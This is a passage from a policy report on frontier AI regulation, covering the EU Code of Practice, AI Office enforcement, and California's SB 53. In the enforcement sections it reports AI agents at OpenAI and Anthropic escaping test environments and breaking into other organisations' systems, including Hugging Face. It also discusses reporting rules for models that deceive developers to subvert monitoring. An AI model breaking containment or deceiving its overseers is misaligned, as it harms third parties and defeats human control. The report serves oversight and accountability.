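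The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have assessed the Code as adequate, so a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. If a provider follows the Code, the Commission focuses on whether the provider is keeping its commitments, is likely to ask it for less information, and may treat its adherence as a mitigating factor when setting a fine.

Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the Commission could accept that a company had carried out every measure and still find that it had not mitigated a risk adequately.

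A harmonised standard, which a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, offers providers stronger protection than the Code. A provider that complies with such a standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must initially assume that it has met the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows the Code must still demonstrate compliance, but has a recognised way to do so. Both Articles let providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard is published.

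Under Article 56, the Commission can also approve a code by implementing act, which would give it "general validity" throughout the EU (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The adequacy assessment is a lesser step and leaves the Code voluntary.

A provider that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests comparing those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. Providers that don't sign may therefore still have to explain their measures by reference to the Code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about these providers.

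Signatories can leave the Code at any time or sign only some chapters, losing the benefits for those they omit. The Code is still a firmer arrangement than the White House or Seoul commitments, which left a company with nothing to comply with once it withdrew. A company that withdraws from the Code keeps all its duties under the Act and must show in another way that it is fulfilling them.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

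The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller, mostly European companies such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Signing mainly commits companies without a model in the upper tier to the transparency and copyright chapters.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the whole Code and xAI has signed part of it. The other eleven include Meta, NVIDIA, Samsung and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of these may have no model in the EU's upper tier.

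Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication, that it would not sign (Khayat, 2025). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from Articles 53 and 55. The company gave up a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, but it has more freedom to argue about what those Articles require.

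### Too heavy or too weak

Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis in the text. The Act's explanatory notes, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, refer to testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Code goes further by making external testing the rule and internal testing alone the exception. The Commission answers that the Code neither creates nor extends any obligation and that providers can choose another route. This is correct in law but slightly understates the Code's effect, because a provider that takes another route is supposed to compare its measures with the Code's. If it uses only internal testers, it will have to explain the lack of external evaluation.

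The complaint about legal uncertainty is also understandable. The Code repeatedly uses the word "appropriate" and often calls for "state of the art" methods, which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a company can't be sure of complying just by matching its most careful competitors. Fifteen months after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still proposing how companies should interpret the commitment on internal responsibilities, with a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarification. The drafters would reply that the science of testing is changing quickly and that precise rules written in 2025 would soon have required outdated tests.

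The costs of the upper tier fall on few companies, most of them very large. Small and medium-sized companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators, and no company has to repeat an assessment that is still valid.

Critics who find the Code too weak can point first to its acceptance criteria, because each company decides how much risk is acceptable and then judges whether its own model is within that limit. The Code does at least require measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification that the AI Office reads, none of which the Seoul commitments secured. The effect of these requirements depends on whether officials have the expertise to recognise a poor justification and the confidence to reject it.

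The choice of risks is also open to a fair objection. Companies must test for the four specified risks, but they examine discrimination, privacy and other threats to fundamental rights only if their own process identifies them as systemic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. Samwald and colleagues include fundamental rights among the types of risk that every signatory must consider, so a company cannot ignore the subject entirely, but it could consider it only briefly.

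Public transparency is probably the weakest part of the chapter. The AI Office receives the full reports, while everyone else gets a summary, and only where the company thinks publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank with the regulator, but it also means researchers and journalists can't easily check whether companies keep their commitments or whether the AI Office notices when they don't.

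CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and a minimum standard that might influence expectations elsewhere. The chapter could have this influence whatever the Code's legal status, because a developer that builds testing and security processes for Europe has little reason to remove them in other markets.

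### What the 2026 omnibus left alone

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed it after consultations in 2025 revealed difficulties in applying the Act. The main change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas or built into regulated products. The first group of these rules now applies from 2 December 2027 and the second from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

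The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 highlights every passage the omnibus added or changed, and nothing is highlighted in Articles 51, 52 and 53, which cover classification, notification and the basic tier. The August 2027 deadline for older models also remains.

One of the package's extensions does affect companies that offer products built on these models. Since 2 August 2026, a separate part of the Act has required systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. It did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

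## The first months of EU enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office supervised companies but could not fine them. If a company carried out its new duties badly, officials could write to it, meet with it and ask it to improve.

### A year of compliance dialogues

The AI Office did this mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short set of questions and answers, says the dialogues are meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it, but it names no practice that any provider changed because of the dialogues.

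In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes that year's supervision as "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents providers, so this account comes from the side being supervised.

Access to models was also voluntary. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at the time that from August 2026 companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

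The most concrete result of the dialogues appeared only after they were no longer the Commission's only tool. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August 2026, Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a formal request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. Those companies had presumably told the AI Office what it wanted to know, but this does not show whether they had also become more careful.

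### The powers since 2 August 2026

The AI Office can now do the following, in rough order of severity:

1. Request information from a provider.
2. Request access to a model in order to evaluate it. Stan reported that this includes evaluation before release.
3. Require the provider to take measures that reduce a risk.
4. Fine the provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover.
5. Have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

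The fifth power could easily cost a company with large European revenue more than the fourth would. It is also the hardest to use on an open model, because the developer cannot take the model back.

The European Commission presents these new powers as a fallback. It says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", that the dialogues with providers will continue and perhaps intensify, and that the AI Office may use its powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Providers therefore have good reason to keep talking to the AI Office.

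The Commission's mildest power is to request information, either by simple request or by formal decision. Companies have a legal duty to supply what the Commission formally asks for, Euractiv explains, but if a company ignores the first request, the Commission has to issue another before it can fine the company for not answering. A slow or reluctant provider can therefore leave a simple request unanswered once without being fined, though this would worsen its relationship with the Commission.

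### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks played them down. The questions presupposed that providers had spent the first year preparing: checking whether their models counted as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, drafting the documentation, appointing a representative, and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

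Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety, but did not say which developers or how many. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

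The AI Office wrote about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal requests on the subject. Euractiv had earlier reported that many other developers had published only sketchy summaries.

Virkkunen returned to the safety requests in two speeches in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the 9th she told the AI Act's scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on the 14th, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, the same three subjects as in August. She had then described the security questions as mainly about preventing people or AI from stealing a model, but in October she included whether models run in environments they cannot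 break out of.

### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The change came because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their testing environments during the summer and into the systems of other organisations. By 9 October the Commission was demanding information from both companies about the incidents, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report in the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

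These questions were much more pointed than the August ones. The companies had to account for every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

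Both companies have replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after the powers took effect, the only publicly known enforcement against the two companies is still the letters the Commission has sent them.

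### Whether the Act covers tests before release

A formal investigation would immediately face a dispute over jurisdiction. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the cases as a test of the rules as much as of the companies. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers argue that they fall outside the AI Office's jurisdiction.

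Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In Dublin she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act. These statements are too general to give either company much legal guidance.

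Bloomberg's sources said that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would not challenge the test itself. It would pursue the provider under its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, using the escaped agent as evidence that the provider had done so badly. Article 55 gives the theory some support because it expressly includes risks that come from developing a model, which suggests that the duty begins before release.

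The lawyers can reasonably reply that the exemption limits the scope of the whole Act, so it should apply before Article 55 does. Article 55's reference to development could then mean risks that arise during development and remain when the model is placed on the market, such as a hidden flaw from tampered training data.

There are at least two arguments that the exemption does not apply, though neither is certain to succeed. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in those conditions. But that wording seems to be aimed at trials that a company plans, and nobody planned these break-ins. The second argument, which may be stronger, relies on the Commission's view that a pre-trained model and its later versions are one model. If an earlier version was already on the market when the test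 went wrong, the Commission could say that the exemption no longer applied. This would depend on the history of each model involved, and a court might not accept the Commission's definition.

The Code does not settle the matter either, because it adds no obligations to the Act. Both companies have signed it, and it extends to models still in development, but if the Act does not cover a test, it is hard to see how the Code could make the test punishable.

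If the lawyers are right, the AI Office depends on voluntary disclosure for the period when the summer's incidents occurred.

### Experts, informants and evaluators

The AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, when Agence Europe reported on it. That is not unreasonably few for supervising a handful of frontier developers, but each of those developers can assign more people to a single model. The AI Office has therefore sought outside help.

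The 60 members of its scientific panel, most of them academics, serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. They raise alerts about systemic risks and advise on evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, are members. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of its other work is at an earlier stage. At its 23 November meeting, members were still discussing the scope of their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk and harmful manipulation.

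According to the European Commission, the AI Office has also opened three reporting channels: a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build products on another company's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for safety, because customers and the public cannot see what happens in a provider's internal tests.

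In a more ambitious project, the AI Office has proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts mostly liked it but had some questions and concerns. The Code makes an exception for companies that can find no qualified evaluator, and the scores would make this exception harder to abuse, because a company would struggle to claim it if the AI Office had already given several evaluators high marks.

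The next step would be embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on it in January 2027. Judging by the European Commission's *Call for participants*, almost all the details are undecided, including whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, who should grade them, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings. Providers do not currently have to accept embedded evaluators. But the Act requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, so if experts come to regard embedding as the state of the art, the AI Office could expect it without a change in the law.

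Embedded evaluators could also address a complaint that three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify details such as compute use and evaluation results, and to follow up its requests for information with its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

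### Evidence of effect after four months

The best evidence so far comes from the copyright requests, and it covers the year without sanctions. Publishing a summary of training data is one of the easier duties in the Act, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Yet a year after the duty began, the AI Office still had to write to more than 30 companies. This suggests that a legal duty without a penalty was not enough to make many providers comply.

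The 30 companies include some that merely failed to answer informal questions. Some of the missing summaries may also have been for older models, whose deadline had not yet passed. Nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing the total number of providers.

Still, the summaries make it unusually easy to test whether enforcement works. A researcher could count the summaries that existed on 23 August 2026 and count again a year later. If many appear in the months after the requests, the threat of a fine is the obvious explanation.

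Nothing similar is possible for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have tightened their containment since the summer, and the Commission has asked them what they changed. But a company whose agent has just broken into someone else's systems has strong reason to do that without pressure from the Commission. Outsiders will not learn what the changes were unless the companies or the AI Office publish the replies.

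The incidents are also poor evidence that enforcement fails. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* pointed out that the Commission gained its powers only days after the first reported incident, the attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. No company yet had to consider a European fine when deciding how securely to run that test. Whether companies now have to do so depends partly on the dispute over the research exemption, which the Commission can avoid as long as it only asks questions.

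## California's SB 53

California has let AI developers decide most of what their duties involve, whereas the EU wrote this into law. The state first considered a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and apply reasonable safeguards, with outside auditors checking their work. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

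Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to a July 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. They based their principles on "trust but verify". The state would trust companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical knowledge, and would give public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

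Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was an attempt to carry out these recommendations. In July 2025 it still required developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2030, of whether they followed their own protocols. By September the audits had gone. In a new analysis under the same title, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The legislature had also:

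- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made assessments of the risks of internal use confidential instead of public;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the annual revenue at which the full duties begin from $100 million to $500 million;
- taken away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers.

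*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. At least one change strengthened the bill, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Newsom has said that it "does a little, not enough".

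### Who is covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the EU threshold, falls well short of California's.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer also had gross revenues, together with its affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but revenue below that threshold could therefore train one of the world's best models and only have to issue a basic report at release, notify the state of serious incidents, be honest in its statements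 about risk and treat whistleblowers fairly. SB 53 sets no fine for such a start-up if it neglects the first three of these duties.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### What the law requires

A large developer must write, publish, and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

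When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with the same information meets the requirement.

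Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The office keeps the summaries confidential and receives them through the same channel as incident reports, at its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI point out that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no law specifies how thorough they must be, it has a reason to make fewer of them or to make them less rigorous. California limits this incentive a little by requiring a company's framework to explain how it assesses internal use.

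Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company can comply without explaining how the model got past its safeguards or how long the company took to notice.

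Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for fines, which depend on how severe the violation is.

### The two definitions

Most of these duties depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The statute defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

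- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final text counts only harm from a single incident. If a criminal group's AI agents broke into a hundred companies and did $20 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but it is unclear whether the law would treat the break-ins as one incident or a hundred. The draft also covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final cyberattack clause does not cover a model that helps a human team shut down a power grid if the humans meaningfully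 supervise it. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for that kind of help, so on this point the law requires less than they already do.

The definition of a critical safety incident narrowed even more between July and September 2025.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without authorisation | Always reportable | Reportable if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
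| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Reportable if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

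SB 53 does not require a developer to tell California that a leading model's weights have been stolen, even by a foreign intelligence service, until someone is hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report the same theft to the AI Office.

Deception is the only event in the table that a company may have to report before anyone comes to harm, and several conditions must be met before the duty applies. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an episode shows greater risk, until they have the details a report is supposed to supply. The category is also easy to overlook. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, summarises the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits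 deception.

### The company writes its own duty

SB 53 lets each developer decide, in its own framework, how hard to test, what result is unacceptable, and which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The state can fine a developer that departs from its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and not violate it.

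Unlike the Seoul commitments, this arrangement makes a company's framework legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose company A promises that four specialists will spend a month testing whether each new model can help build a biological weapon, and company B promises "appropriate" testing. Both then release a model after a week of testing. Only A has clearly broken the law, although B may never have intended to test for longer. A can avoid another violation by testing for the full month or, more cheaply, by copying B's wording.

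The law limits this somewhat by requiring a company to cover all ten subjects in its framework and to publish a reason when it materially changes the framework. But no provision forbids weakening a framework, and no one has to approve the reason. Because a company has 30 days to publish a change, it may even be able to relax a rule, release a model that would have broken it, and publish the change afterwards, though a court might hold the company to the version that was public at the time of the release.

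The fine is small relative to the largest developers' finances, which ought to make them less nervous about specific promises. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, both in early 2026. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would have been about $600 million for Anthropic. Yet both companies wrote separate, more general documents for legal purposes, which suggests that they care about more than the fine. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would bring bad publicity and help anyone suing it over actual harm.

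### OpenAI's second framework

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance document, on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026. The company says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it designed the document to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several frontier AI laws. The document serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that OpenAI publishes under the EU Code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in place and covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", according to the company's announcement of the new framework (OpenAI, 2026).

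OpenAI sorts cyberattack, weapons and loss-of-control capabilities into three tiers each, but does not attach particular safeguards to any tier. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to the model "as appropriate", and says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Its one firm-sounding promise is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and gives no number.

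In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework seemed to require for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity. It could make that accusation because OpenAI had tied a safeguard to a rating. A similar accusation would be much harder to make under the May document, which is less definite. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the new text to avoid such accusations, and OpenAI had respectable reasons for a separate document. Its own definitions of severe harm differ from the legal ones, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute thresholds.

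SB 53 still has some bearing on OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI falsely claimed to be following it, the company could breach the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also go further and argue that the document is itself a frontier AI framework under the statute. The statute defines such a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description whatever OpenAI calls it. No court has ruled on this, but if one agreed, a company could not exempt its detailed promises from the statute by publishing a second set.

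### The first year

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute, which grades companies on safety, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The timing suggests that the laws prompted companies to publish, but California's influence cannot be separated from Europe's on this evidence.

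OpenAI's new framework also adds some detail about model-weight security, the subject on which the White House signatories had disclosed least. It describes screening staff, monitoring for unusual activity, and requiring several people to approve access to weights. SB 53 may not be the reason OpenAI disclosed this, since the OECD's voluntary questionnaire had also covered insider threats. But under SB 53, OpenAI can be fined if it doesn't follow the practices it describes.

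OpenAI denied the February accusation and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a broader accusation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The system cards included assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, with a "Critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity, but that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance.

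The accusation is stronger on loss of control than on the missing tiers in general. OpenAI never clearly promised to publish a tier for each model, only to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But it also said that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and the statute requires a large developer to publish a summary of each such assessment and its results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess the model, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI's best reply is probably that other material in the system card amounts to a summary, and the statute does not specify how detailed one must be.

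The incident-reporting duty had its first serious test that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an Office of Emergency Services official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

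Twelve days later, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public (California Attorney General's office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

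From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. These anonymised, aggregated summaries will provide the first official figures. If even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify as a critical safety incident, the first incident summary may include very few.

### Trust with little verification

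Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure as a way to learn enough to regulate well later. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as a response to the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. If companies disclose what they do and why, and the state records what goes wrong, legislators will eventually have evidence about which practices are worth requiring. According to Gallagher's summary, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the law's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to choose the best ones.

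Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said it would formalise practices that many frontier companies "already follow". By that account the law would change little at those companies, but it also stops rivals from saving money by publishing nothing, which voluntary commitments could not do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

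The main objection is that SB 53 relies on trusting developers and does little to verify their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in November 2025 that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and that enforcement would therefore depend on news reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. A small nonprofit made the first two public accusations by reading OpenAI's documents, which fits this prediction well. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only "partial or vague alignment" with them.

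Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic about what the state can verify, but they concede much of the objection when they list the work that remains. They say California has not yet settled which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks must be, or how officials should sort through information about incidents. They also want stronger arrangements for outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The group is well informed but not entirely independent. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

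The missing audits matter most for breaches that outsiders can't detect. Anyone can notice that a framework or risk summary is missing, as the Midas Project did without inside access, but outsiders can't tell whether a company ran the tests it describes or whether its monitoring works. An audit would help with that, but not with vague promises. Gallagher points out that an auditor checking Anthropic against its compliance document would probably pass it, because the document is easy to comply with. She prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert body outside the companies writes the standards and a regulator oversees that body. This would answer Ball's worry about legislators choosing technical rules, but no such body exists for AI.

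Without audits, the state has to rely heavily on insiders, so SB 53's whistleblower protection matters. The protection is strong but narrow. It applies to a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If the company then punishes the employee and a court finds that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

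Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left too few people covered. An engineer who builds training infrastructure, or a contractor who tests models, may well be the first to see a danger but have no protection under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report that their company is breaking the law, including SB 53. But the general law helps less when the danger breaks no law, and SB 53 prohibits very little. If a company's framework promises only "appropriate" containment, an engineer who thinks the containment is dangerously weak may struggle to name the rule it violates.

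## New York, Illinois and the unsettled federal position

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, and each has added a provision similar to one that California's legislature removed from its own bill. New York's law lets a regulator make rules, and Illinois's requires outside audits. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government still has no frontier AI statute and relies on voluntary testing and a voluntary accord. The White House and some members of Congress have tried to override the state laws.

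### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a much stricter bill. According to AEI, a free-market think tank, an early version covered models that cost $100 million or more to train and required set testing procedures and regular third-party audits. AEI opposed it, arguing that the real danger with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to the materials, not from AI.

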